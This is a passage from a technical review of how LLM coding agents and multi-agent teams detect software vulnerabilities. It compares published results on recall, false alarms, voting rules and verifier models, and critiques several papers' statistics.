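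Codex made far fewer reports than Claude Code, but a slightly larger share of them were real in both groups. It made about 32 tool calls per report, compared with 21 for Claude Code, and Li and colleagues suggest that this extra checking explains its lower share of false alarms. Codex labelled the reports as real or false, including its own. People checked 621 of the labels across all the tools and agreed with 94% of them. The experiment cannot measure how many flaws either agent missed. Codex missed 40% of the known C and C++ flaws, so its short lists are not evidence that it misses few.

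The researchers read 355 reports from all the tools to work out why false alarms occur, and then had Codex classify the rest. Claude Code's 103 false alarms, in both groups of languages, had the following main causes:

- In 43 cases, it misjudged what a piece of code does and treated something harmless as part of a flaw. One of the tools took a variable named `new` for a pointer to newly reserved memory and warned that it might be null.
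- In 20 cases, it did not follow the program far enough into other functions. It reported a leak in a function that can fail without releasing its memory, although the calling function does the cleaning up whenever this happens.
- In 19 cases, it overlooked a check, a cleaning step or a release of memory along the path.
- In 15 cases, it followed a path that the program cannot take. The text editor Vim has two functions of the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system. A model assumed that one call would go to the Haiku version and the next to the Windows version, which cannot happen in a single build.

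The other six involved misunderstood language features, impossible values or data types. Many reports contained more than one mistake, and the researchers assigned each report to the first category that applied, starting with misjudged code. This makes that category larger than it would be if they had counted every mistake. Misjudged code also accounts for 63% of the 5,896 false alarms from all the tools, but nearly half of those cases came from one specialised Java detector, IRIS with GPT-4, so the overall share is weak evidence about general agents.

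### Eleven Python web applications in 2025

An earlier test on Python used models that are now several generations old. For Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), the company ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini on 11 open-source web applications with more than 800,000 lines of Python in total. Its researchers then checked all 445 reports by hand. Claude Code had found 46 real vulnerabilities with a precision of 14%, and Codex had found 21 with a precision of 18%. (Semgrep calls this figure the "true positive rate", a term that usually means recall.)

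| Flaw type | Claude Code: real / reported | Codex: real / reported |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | 6 / 58 | 5 / 37 |
| Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) | 13 / 59 | 0 / 5 |
| Path traversal | 5 / 36 | 8 / 17 |
| SQL injection | 2 / 38 | 0 / 5 |
| Server-side request forgery | 8 / 65 | 8 / 23 |
| Cross-site scripting | 12 / 74 | 0 / 28 |

In an IDOR, a user can open another user's record by changing the record's number in a request, because the program does not check who owns it. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes the server send a request to an address the attacker chooses.

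Semgrep concludes that the agents understood context fairly well but struggled to follow data across functions and files, which is necessary for finding SQL injection and cross-site scripting. The injection results support the conclusion about following data. The conclusion about context relies heavily on one application, where all ten of Claude Code's IDOR reports were correct. In the other ten applications, only 3 of its 49 IDOR reports were correct.

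The prompt told the agent that somebody had reported several vulnerabilities of the type in question and asked it to find them all. This may have increased the number of false alarms by encouraging the agent to report flaws even in safe code. Semgrep could not measure recall because nobody knows every flaw in a real program. It also withheld the applications' names while their developers repaired the flaws, so other researchers could not repeat the test on the same code.

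### What newer agents find

Newer agents have been more precise, although on different code. *Revelio* (2026), which presents a detector for memory errors, tested general agents in June 2026 on codebases with 100 known vulnerabilities. Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.7, found 53 of them, and 49% of its 107 claims were false. Codex with GPT-5.5 found 39. For web applications, GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* describes the company's own agent as very effective at finding authentication bypasses and IDORs, two categories in which most reports in Semgrep's test were false alarms.

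The most recent results are for agents reviewing proposed changes to a program, where they know roughly where to look. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into C, C++ and Rust projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Agents could read the change and the rest of the repository, and received credit only if they explained the actual cause of the flaw. The share of vulnerabilities they found ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. With the same tools and settings, GPT-6 Sol found 76.2% and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol found 55.8%, which suggests that newer models are improving at this task.

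In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw. For example, a nine-line change to the download tool curl left a request pointing to memory after the program had released it. All eight agents reported on the file. Four claimed that the program never released the memory, and the three GPT agents described a logic error. A test that accepted any report on the right file would have counted these as successes. The benchmark does not measure precision, because a report that doesn't match the known flaw may still describe a real one.

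Agents have more trouble locating flaws when they have no code change to guide them. *VulnGym* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a repository and the title and description of a published vulnerability. The agents had to identify where outside input enters the program, where it does damage, and the path between the two. Of the 31 vulnerabilities with the longest paths, the best of nine combinations of model and agent software located both ends of a path for only seven.

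Among 347 failures by these nine agents, 27% placed neither the entry point nor the dangerous operation in the right file, and 30% reached a right file but not the right line. In another 23%, the agent found the dangerous operation but not the entry point, compared with 9% in which it found only the entry point. The remaining 11% contained no usable answer. The scoring was strict, since both locations had to be within five lines of the reference. The models were also open-weight, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2, so the figures do not measure what the strongest commercial models could do. But these agents were given a description of the flaw, which an agent searching for unknown flaws would not have.

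### Different reports from identical scans

Semgrep also repeated its 2025 search for IDORs three times on three of the Python applications, using the same prompt and code each time. In one application the agent reported 3, then 6, then 11 flaws, and the lists overlapped only partly. Semgrep suspects that agents lose details when they summarise what they have read to save space, but it did not test this.

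Results that change between scans also disrupt vulnerability tracking. Tracking programs often treat a flaw as fixed when it disappears from a scan. If an agent fails to report an unfixed flaw, the program closes the case and then opens a new one when a later scan finds the flaw again.

Later tests found the same instability. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three scans of the same web plugins, although Gemini came close. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) scanned Pillow, a Python image library, ten times and obtained 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every scan and 55 in just one.

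Some findings recur across runs much more often than others. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), the security company Snyk ran models five times on JavaScript code and compared their findings with those of its own static analyser. Of the 158 findings that matched the analyser's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of those that did not match, only 14% appeared in all five and about half appeared in only one. The unmatched findings may include real flaws that the analyser cannot detect, so a finding that appears only once is not necessarily false.

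### Whether repeated scans find the missing flaws

If a flaw turns up in some runs but not in others, more runs should find more flaws. *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), estimates how many such flaws a single run misses. Its title refers to scans that report no findings, which leave the user unable to tell whether the code is safe or the model happened to miss a flaw this time. The researchers chose 50 published vulnerabilities that models detected in some runs but not in others, and ran 50 models ten times on each, for 25,000 trials in total. On average, a single run of the strongest model would find 26.7 of the 50.

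If a model has a probability p of finding a flaw in each run, and the runs are independent, its chance of finding the flaw at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 53.4% for every flaw, which gives the average of 26.7, four runs would find about 48 of the 50. The same average could come from 25 flaws that the model finds 97% of the time and 25 that it finds 10% of the time. Four runs would then find only about 34, because repeated runs would mostly find the easy flaws again, and the expected number would not pass 45 until the sixteenth run.

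In the study, repeated scans with the strongest model cost $41 to reach an 80% chance of finding at least 45 of the 50 flaws, while a portfolio of cheap models cost less than $1. A different model may easily find a flaw that the strongest one usually misses, and cheap models can make many attempts for the price of one expensive scan. A single model's score in one pass is therefore a poor guide to the cheapest way of finding these flaws, though the comparison does not show that any one cheap model is better than the expensive one.

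The researchers left out flaws that every model finds every time and flaws that no model ever finds. Repeating a scan does not help with either kind. In Semgrep's 2026 test, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in all eight runs, even when it was given only the vulnerable function. The choice of vulnerabilities therefore favours repetition, and the costs do not apply to an ordinary collection of flaws.

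The target also sets no limit on false alarms. If half of the extra reports appear in only one run, as in Snyk's test, each new scan adds reports that somebody has to check, and checking them could cost far more than the scans. In a project with unknown flaws, nobody can tell when the scans have found 90% of them.

### Flaws that no finder reports

A verifier can only remove candidates, as in the 1,000-function example, so a team's recall can't exceed the finder's. In Li and colleagues' C and C++ test, a perfect verifier would raise Codex's precision from 40.5% to 100% and leave its recall at 60%.

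The limit can be much lower if a team narrows its search before any agent reads the code. Wu and colleagues built a system that turns past security fixes into rules. An ordinary program finds the places in a project that match a rule and discards those that look harmless. Agents then examine the rest, and the final stages try to reproduce the surviving reports by running the code. Of 21 flaws that later became public, only five reached the agents, so neither the agents nor the final tests could have caught the other 16.

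Several agents together find more flaws than any one of them, but they still miss some. In Yang and colleagues' study, eight agents together found 242 of the 265 flaws (91.3%), while the best single agent found 78.1%. The 23 flaws that all eight missed are far more than the researchers would expect if the agents' errors were independent.

A wrong diagnosis can also make the team miss a flaw that a finder has almost located. In the curl example, a verifier should reject the claim that the program never releases the memory, because the program does release it, but too early. The team then misses the real flaw unless the verifier also searches the surrounding code for other problems, which is a finder's job.

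## How teams divide the search and combine their verdicts

A verifier can't recover a flaw that the finders missed, so a team's recall depends on how its finders divide the work. In some teams, several agents examine the same code in different roles, with one looking for security holes, another for logic errors and a third for slow code. In other teams, every agent gets the same instructions but a different part of the codebase.

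When several agents judge the same function, they may disagree, so the team needs a rule for combining their verdicts. This is rarely necessary if the agents read different files, and the team mostly has to merge their reports and remove duplicates.

### Three voting rules

In union voting, the team flags a piece of code if any agent flags it. Majority voting requires more than half of the agents to flag it. With a weighted score, each agent's verdict has a fixed weight, and the team flags the code if the total passes a threshold.

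Suppose three agents each have a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 20%, and their errors are independent. The number of agents that must agree then has a large effect on both errors:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 60% | 20% |
| Any of the three (union) | 93.6% | 48.8% |
| At least two of the three (majority) | 64.8% | 10.4% |
| All three | 21.6% | 0.8% |

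In this example, three agents each catch 60% of flaws and correctly clear 80% of safe code, and their errors are independent. Under union voting, the team flags code if any agent does. It therefore misses only the flaws that all three agents miss, or 0.4³ = 6.4% of them, but it wrongly flags 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of safe code. Majority voting gives the team higher recall and fewer false alarms than a single agent, because each agent is right more often than wrong on both flawed and safe code. If each agent's recall were only 40%, majority voting would lower the team's recall to 35.2%.

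These gains require agents that make different mistakes, because three agents that always agree perform no better than one. The agents must also be able to tell vulnerable code from safe code. If three independent agents each flag 45% of the vulnerable functions and 45% of the safe ones, union voting flags 83.4% of both kinds and majority voting flags 42.5% of both. Under either rule, the flagged code is no more likely to be vulnerable than the rest.

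### MultiVer's four roles

MultiVer, which Rajan published in February 2026, has four agents: a security agent, a correctness agent that checks exception handling and input validation, a performance agent that looks for inefficient algorithms, and a style agent that assesses code quality. The system first checks the code against fixed patterns for known problems. It then retrieves five similar pieces of code from a collection of 1,199 labelled examples, along with three descriptions of how flaws arise and how developers fix them. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the code with this material and returns "pass", "warning" or "fail", with a confidence level. The style agent never calls the model, and the correctness agent calls it only if the patterns find nothing or the code is complex.

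Union voting flags the code if either the security or the correctness agent returns a warning or a fail. The weighted score multiplies each agent's verdict (0 for a pass, 0.5 for a warning, 1 for a fail) by the agent's confidence and weight, then adds the results. The weights are 0.45 for security, 0.35 for correctness, 0.15 for performance and 0.05 for style. If the security agent returns a fail with confidence 0.8, the correctness agent returns a warning with confidence 0.6 and the other two return passes, the score is 0.45 × 1 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.465.

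In the February 2026 version of the paper, Rajan tested the team on 202 Python samples from PyVul, 100 of them vulnerable and 102 repaired. The table adds a baseline program that flags every sample as vulnerable. Precision and F1 for weighted voting and for the version without retrieval are calculated from the two published rates.

| Setting | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
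| Union voting | 82.7% | 85.0% | 48.8% | 61.4% |
| Union voting, no retrieved examples | 92.0% | 94.1% | 48.9% | 63.9% |
| Weighted voting | 37.7% | 35.3% | 51.2% | 43.4% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 66.2% |

Under union voting, the team flagged a slightly larger share of the repaired code than of the vulnerable code. With about 100 samples of each kind, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance, and so could the small gap in the other direction under weighted voting. The amount of code flagged varies greatly between settings, but the team did not clearly distinguish vulnerable from repaired code in any of them. The program that flags everything has a higher F1 than the team has in any setting.

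Retrieval follows the same pattern. Removing the retrieved examples raised recall by 9.3 points and the false positive rate by 9.1. Rajan suggests that the examples tie the model's analysis to known patterns, so it reports fewer flaws, real or not. False alarms can occur when two functions, such as `get_url()` and `get_safe_url()`, differ by a single validation call and the model flags both because they handle a URL.

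The two published rates for union voting correspond to an accuracy of 48.5% and an MCC of −0.03, about what random guessing would give. Rajan tested MultiVer only on Python, so there are no results for C or C++.

### The case for favouring recall

Rajan defends union voting by arguing that a missed vulnerability can lead to a breach, while a false alarm only takes an engineer time to review. MultiVer's recall was 1.4 percentage points higher than that of a GPT-3.5 model Quan and colleagues had trained on labelled vulnerabilities. Rajan considers one or two more detections per 100 flaws worth roughly twice as many false alarms for each real flaw found, at least in an audit before release.

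Missing a flaw may well be that much worse than raising a false alarm, but the same argument favours flagging everything, which misses nothing and takes no computation. A team that favours recall is therefore only useful if the code it clears is safer than average. MultiVer, which costs $0.46 and takes 55 seconds per sample, cleared about 33 of the 202 samples, and about 17 of those were vulnerable. An engineer who skipped the cleared samples would save 16% of the reading and miss 17% of the flaws, about the same as skipping 33 samples at random.

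MultiVer might still do better on ordinary safe code, which should be easier to recognize as safe than a repaired function. The comparison with other systems is only approximate because Rajan took their scores from Quan and colleagues but tested MultiVer only on the 202 of 300 test samples that were purely Python.

The paper's evidence that the extra roles help is incomplete. The security agent alone had a recall of 65.7%, and Rajan credits the other agents for the full team's recall being 17 points higher. But under union voting, adding an agent cannot lower recall, and even one that flagged code at random would raise it. The paper would need to show that the extra agents raised recall by more than the false positive rate, but it gives no false positive rate for the security agent alone. It does give both rates for weighted and union voting, and switching from weighted to union raised recall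 by 45.0 points and the false positive rate by 49.7.

### CodeX-Verify's four specialists

MultiVer takes its roles and weights from CodeX-Verify, an earlier system that looks for bugs of all kinds in Python code (Rajan, 2025, *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*). CodeX-Verify's four agents apply fixed rules and never call a language model, so its results are about the division into roles, not about any model's ability.

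The paper gives a mathematical argument for using specialist agents, based on mutual information, which measures how much an agent's output reduces uncertainty about whether the code has a bug. If the agents' outputs are independent among buggy samples and among correct samples, several informative agents together provide more information than any one alone. Each further agent adds less than the one before. Rajan found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.25 between the agents' scores and concluded that they detect different bugs.

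The theorem covers the information in the agents' outputs but not the rule that combines them, and a poor rule can turn four informative outputs into a verdict worse than the best agent's own. Low correlations are also weak evidence, because agents that react to irrelevant features of the code would be nearly uncorrelated too.

Rajan tested all 15 combinations of the agents on 29 samples. The published rates imply that 24 samples had bugs and 5 did not.

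| Agents | Bugs found | Correct samples flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 19 of 24 | 2 of 5 | 75.9% |
| Security alone | 1 of 24 | 0 of 5 | 20.7% |
| Performance alone | 0 of 24 | 0 of 5 | 17.2% |
| Style alone | 0 of 24 | 0 of 5 | 17.2% |
| Correctness and performance | 20 of 24 | 2 of 5 | 79.3% |
| All four | 18 of 24 | 2 of 5 | 72.4% |
| Flagging everything | 24 of 24 | 5 of 5 | 82.8% |

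The paper's main claim is that four agents are 39.7 percentage points more accurate than one, but its 32.8% figure for one agent is the average of all four, two of which flagged nothing. The correctness agent alone was more accurate than the full team, and flagging everything would have been more accurate than any combination of agents.

In the main test, on 99 samples, the full team flagged 54 of the 71 buggy samples (76%) and 14 of the 28 correct ones (50%). Its accuracy was 68.7%, again below the 71.7% that flagging every sample would achieve. However, it flagged buggy code more often than correct code, with an MCC of 0.25, so it had some ability to tell them apart. Claude had written 70 of the 99 samples, and their bugs may be easier to recognise than those in real projects.

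Rajan suggests that two agents did better than four because the security and style agents add noise when the task is to find bugs of all kinds. The results for the 15 combinations support this only for the security agent. Adding it to any combination that included the correctness agent lowered accuracy by 6.9 points, or two of the 29 samples, while adding the style agent never changed accuracy.

A team of several language-model agents gets several attempts at each sample, and a single agent run equally often may gain just as much. The MultiVer paper does not compare its four roles with one agent that runs repeatedly and flags the code if any run does. Both systems come from the same researcher, who tested them only on Python, so their results do not rule out benefits from other roles in other teams.

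### Votes among different models

Researchers can also train each model in a team on a different view of the code, to try to make the models' mistakes differ. Grasso, Liguori and colleagues did this with small models and real C and C++ functions in *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble* (2026). They trained one model on source text, another on syntax trees, which show how expressions and statements are nested, and a third on control-flow graphs, which show the orders in which a program's parts can run. The source-text model did best on memory errors such as buffer overflows, while the control-flow model did best on flaws that involve timing or the release of resources.

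The researchers compared majority voting with a hybrid rule. The hybrid rule flags a function if the source-text model flags it, or if both of the other models do. On a balanced test set, the results were as follows, with the false positive rates calculated from the published accuracy and recall:

| | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-text model alone | 74% | 72% | 73% | 28% |
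| Majority of three | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Hybrid rule | 79% | 77% | 78% | 23% |

Majority voting slightly reduced both types of error, as expected for detectors that are right more often than wrong. The results for the hybrid rule, however, cannot be correct as published. The rule flags every function that the source-text model flags, so on the same test functions its false positive rate must be at least that model's 28%. A higher recall is plausible, but a lower false positive rate would require a different rule or different test functions from those the researchers describe.

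In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities*, Zibaeirad (2025) tested how much agreement a vote should require. Ten older open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters judged both vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel, which is written mostly in C. The table gives the number of correct answers from three of the models and from a vote requiring 70% of the ten to agree.

| | Vulnerable code flagged | Patched code cleared | Total correct |
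|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 286 | 17 | 303 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88 | 210 | 298 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 146 | 174 | 320 |
| Vote of ten models | 179 | 136 | 315 |

Some models flag nearly everything and others flag little, and the vote's flagging rate is in between. Its errors are more balanced than those of either Llama model, but it gets slightly fewer answers right than Gemma 2 27B.

In another test, Zibaeirad named the relevant flaw in the prompt and required 60% agreement. The vote was 60% to 62% accurate, 10 to 12 points above the average model. With the same kind of prompt but a 70% requirement, the vote got only 292 answers right, the same as the worst single model. This is weak evidence for voting, because the gain disappeared when one more model had to agree.

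Majority voting can also discard correct minority verdicts. In one case, an old flaw in a Linux file system allowed a malformed directory to use up the processor's time. Only two of the ten models flagged the vulnerable code, so a majority vote cleared it. Union voting would have kept the flaw, along with every false alarm from the ten models.

### Independent workers and a central planner

Union voting doesn't have to add false alarms if each agent tests its own claims before reporting them. David and Gervais (2026) compared five team designs under this condition in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*. They built 20 small network services with one vulnerability each, ten in Python and ten in C, and ran each design with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. The agents could read the source code in half of the 600 runs and could only send requests to the running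 service in the other half. A detection counted as validated if the agent named the right type of flaw and an ordinary program confirmed the flaw's effect.

| Design | How it works | Validated detections | Cost per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Tests its claims in order until one succeeds | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Independent workers | Three such agents work separately, and the best result counts | 64.2% | $0.143 |
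| Peer voting | Three agents each vote for one type of flaw, and the team tests the top one or two | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Central planner | A planner ranks the claims, and a specialist tests only the first | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Hybrid | Two branches test one claim each | 51.7% | $0.155 |

Peer voting and the central planner did worse than a single agent and cost more per detection. However, these designs differ in how many claims they can test as well as in how their agents communicate. The single agent works through its whole list, whereas the planner's team stops after one claim, even if the second would have been right. A planner that could test its whole list might do much better, so the results are stronger evidence against discarding candidates early than against planning.

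The three independent workers made 77 validated detections in 120 runs, compared with 61 for the single agent. Going by the published figures, they cost about $7.50 more in total, or roughly $0.47 for each of the 16 additional detections, which is eight times the single agent's average cost per detection. If each worker had the single agent's 50.8% chance of success on every service and their results were independent, at least one of the three would succeed in 88% of runs. At least one succeeded in only 64.2%, because the services varied in difficulty and the workers tended to succeed or fail on the same ones.

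The benefit also depended on what the agents could access. When they could only send requests, three workers had a validated detection rate 20 points higher than a single agent's, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 33.3 points. When they could read the source code, the difference was 6.7 points, with an interval of 0 to 15. The advantage of three workers is therefore small and uncertain for teams that audit source code.

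Unusually, this experiment tested the same teams on both Python and C. Across all five designs, they made validated detections in 74.3% of the runs on the Python services and 25.3% of those on the C services. A detection required the agent to trigger the flaw as well as recognise it, so the gap does not show how much more often agents overlook flaws in C. With only ten small services per language, the choice of flaws may also explain part of the difference.

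### Giving agents different parts of the code

None of these services was large enough to require dividing the code. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested dividing code on 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. They collected 2,457 bugs present at the start of 2025 and fixed by the maintainers over the next 18 months. Only some were security flaws. When the researchers asked a coding agent to audit a whole project, it reported a handful of problems and found less than 1% of the known bugs.

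The researchers then divided the files among separate sessions. Each of the most complex files got its own session, and the rest were grouped by directory, with up to 60,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) per group. Every session received its files in full, a description of the project, and excerpts from functions in other files that call its code or that its code calls. The agent could also open the rest of the project, so it could still find a bug that spanned two groups.

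Recall rose about tenfold. The best configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, found 20.8% of the known bugs. But the division produced an average of 37 sessions per project, so much of the gain may come from the extra work rather than from how the researchers divided it. Across models, recall correlated strongly with the number of findings (0.94), while precision barely changed.

At most 8.1% of any configuration's findings matched a known bug. This match rate is a poor measure of false alarms because the code also contained bugs that maintainers had not fixed. A panel of language models tried to demonstrate a sample of the findings and judged about 85% of the sample to be real. People then checked 180 of these findings without knowing the panel's answers. They agreed with the panel in 93% of cases, excluding those that either side considered inconclusive.

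### Anthropic's 45 coordinating agents

The sessions in *PROBE* did not communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents could decide among themselves where to search. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a shared forum and a virtual machine each, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent made the final decision on whether each was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran independent agents, each assigned a section of the code. The main results are for the Claude Mythos Preview model.

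| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per vulnerability | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |
| Search area | Anywhere in the projects | Assigned sections of the core code |

By this count, the coordinating agents were about three times as efficient. But the independent agents were told to look in the core directories, while roughly half of the coordinating agents' findings were outside them. Flaws in core code may be harder to find because it has often had more attention from developers and earlier auditors. When Anthropic counted only findings in the core directories, the two methods used about as many tokens per vulnerability. Much of the coordinating agents' apparent advantage therefore came from being free to search where flaws were easier to find, and the experiment does not show that coordination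 makes agents better at finding flaws in the same code.

That freedom still helps a team that wants to find as many flaws as possible, but it doesn't replace assigned searches. The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. A team that has to cover a particular component would do better to assign agents to it than to rely on them to choose it.

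The totals also depend on the arbiter, which could raise them by accepting false candidates or lower them by rejecting real flaws. Anthropic gives no error rate for it. The totals don't show how many vulnerabilities remain in the 15 projects. The coordinating agents were still finding new ones at a roughly constant rate late in the run, which suggests that they had not found them all.

The number of vulnerabilities found also depended on the model. A coordinating team that used Claude Opus 4.8 found 41, less than a sixth of the Mythos Preview team's total.

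Anthropic reports that the coordinating agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability as they worked, whereas Rajan assigned roles in advance. Anthropic predicts that coordinating teams will eventually outperform uncoordinated search. However, the experiment did not test agents on the same code with the same budget but without the forum, so the effect of specialisation remains unknown.

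Agents built on the same model do not always make different choices on their own. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, in which agents built a game together, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their first line of work the same name. If agents choose which files to read just as uniformly, many will search the same places. Assigning each agent a section avoids this.

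Discussion doesn't guarantee that a team will use what only one member knows, either. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence was divided among individual agents. After a discussion and a vote, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. The task didn't involve code, but agents that have read different files are in a similar position when they vote on a flaw that only one of them has traced.

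## A second model that reviews the reports

Voting uses the agents' verdicts but not their reasons. A team can instead give the finders' reports to another agent, which compares them with the code and accepts, challenges or rejects each one. This verifier does not run the program and relies only on the source code and the finders' arguments. Review therefore takes few resources, but a persuasive report of a nonexistent flaw may convince the verifier too.

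### GPTLens, an early auditor and critic

*Large Language Model-Powered Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes GPTLens, an early version for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. One or two "auditors" each propose up to three vulnerabilities, and a "critic" scores every proposal for correctness, severity and profit to an attacker. GPT-4 plays both roles. The researchers expected it to catch its own mistakes because the critic only has to judge a named flaw in one function, while the auditor has to search a whole contract for flaws. In one case, the auditor reported a call to another contract, and the critic pointed out that the supposed call only writes a log entry.

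The experiment ran the system three times on each of 13 contracts with a known flaw. An auditor that could name only one flaw named the right one in 13 of the 39 trials. When it proposed three flaws, at least one was right in 25 trials. The critic chose a right one in 18 trials, compared with 7 for a random choice. With a second auditor, the critic's choice was right in 23. The critic clearly did better than chance, but every contract was vulnerable, so it only had to rank the proposals, whereas a verifier for ordinary code must often reject all of them.

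### How the 3+1 system works

Wang (2026), in *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection*, describes a team of three finders and one verifier for C and C++ code, published in April 2026. It works in four steps:

1. Three copies of the DeepSeek-V3 model read the same function at the same time. One follows data, control flow and memory operations, another looks for known CWE types, and the third looks for missing error handling and unusual inputs.
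2. Each finder returns a yes or no, the CWE numbers, a severity, the supporting lines of code and a confidence level.
3. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from a different developer, receives the function and all three reports. Its instructions are to look for contradictions between the reports, check that the code supports each claim, and look for obvious flaws that all three finders missed.
4. The verifier returns "accept", "challenge" or "reject", together with its own final yes or no.

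Wang chose a verifier from a different model family than the finders so that it would be less likely to repeat their mistakes. The verifier is also small enough to run on a local graphics card, with no fee per request.

The paper gives two incompatible decision rules. In the published algorithm, the verifier's final yes or no decides whether a function is flagged, and the finders' majority vote is used only if the verifier gives no answer. Another passage says a function is flagged if either the verifier or most finders answer yes. Under that rule, the verifier could not overturn a majority that voted yes, so it could not have removed the false positives that the paper says it removed. The results must therefore come from the first rule. The verifier's challenges to the finders' reports have no effect of their own, because nothing is sent back to the finders.

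### What the verifier removed

The test used 262 functions from Juliet, the synthetic test set, of which 132 were vulnerable and 130 were repaired. Every configuration found all 132 flaws, so the configurations differed only in their false positives.

| Configuration | Safe samples flagged | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One finder | 106 of 130 (81.5%) | 55.5% | 71.4% | 0.32 |
| Three finders, majority vote | 119 of 130 (91.5%) | 52.6% | 68.9% | 0.21 |
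| Three finders and verifier | 78 of 130 (60.0%) | 62.9% | 77.2% | 0.50 |
| Flagging everything | 130 of 130 (100%) | 50.4% | 67.0% | 0 |

The verifier corrected 41 of the 119 false alarms and discarded none of the 132 true findings. The difference is far too large to be chance, but the team still flagged most of the safe code. The result also doesn't rule out a small error rate on true findings, because a verifier that wrongly rejected 2% of them would still keep all 132 about 7% of the time.

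Without the verifier, three finders did worse than one. Wang attributes this to more finders naming more CWE types, which increases false alarms. Majority voting alone could produce the same result. If three independent finders each flagged 81.5% of the safe samples, a majority would flag 91.0%, almost exactly the published rate. The paper does not give separate rates for the other two roles, so the match may be partly coincidence.

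The experiment also did not include a team of one finder and one verifier. Recall was already 100% with one finder, and adding two more increased the number of false alarms, so the extra finders may be unnecessary. Wang argues that they help to name the flaw, since the three finders' combined list always included the right CWE type. However, the scoring gives credit if any type on the list is right and does not penalise wrong ones, so it favours long lists.

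The full team cost $0.0021 per sample in model fees, compared with $0.0006 for one finder. It took 68 seconds instead of 14, and the verifier accounted for most of that time.

### Where review helped and where it failed

The false positive rate after review varied greatly between types of flaw:

| Flaw type | Safe samples still flagged |
|---|---|
| Null pointer dereference | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Unchecked return value | 2 of 10 (20%) |
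| Memory leak | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Uninitialized variable | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Command injection | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Double free | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Heap buffer overflow | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Integer overflow | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Division by zero | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Stack buffer overflow | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Format string | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Use after free | 7 of 7 (100%) |
| Uncontrolled memory allocation | 8 of 8 (100%) |
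| Resource exhaustion | 10 of 10 (100%) |

Wang attributes the variation to how developers repair each type. Fixing a null pointer usually adds a visible check, so the repaired function looks different from the flawed one. Fixing a use-after-free error may only reorder a few operations, so the two versions look almost the same.

This explanation fits both ends of the table better than the middle. In the paper's example of an integer overflow, the repaired function has a visible check that returns early if a size exceeds a limit, yet the team flagged it. The finders treated the arithmetic as dangerous, and the verifier did not overrule them. Each type has at most ten safe samples, so a single answer changes a rate by at least ten percentage points. An appendix also gives conflicting rates for three types, including 10% for command injection and 90% for integer overflow.

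The verifier left all 25 safe samples of the last three types flagged as flawed. The finders must have flagged them first, because the verifier never turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

### Function names that may give the answer away

Juliet's test files contain a flawed function named `bad()` and a repaired one named `good()`. Wang mentions these names but does not report hiding them from the models. If the names were left in, a model could use them to tell the two versions apart without understanding the code.

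If the finders saw the names, they made little use of them, since they flagged 91.5% of the repaired functions. The verifier cleared 41 repaired functions and no flawed ones, which could be the result of hints in the names or of careful review. The names alone do not explain why it cleared most of the null pointer repairs and none of the use-after-free repairs. Nobody has published a repeat of the test with neutral names, so the verifier's benefit on Juliet may be overstated.

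### When review raises precision

Wang also offers a theorem about precision. Suppose the finders produce TP true reports and FP false ones, and the verifier removes a share r of the false reports and, by mistake, a share m of the true ones. Then

precision after review = TP(1 − m) / (TP(1 − m) + FP(1 − r)).

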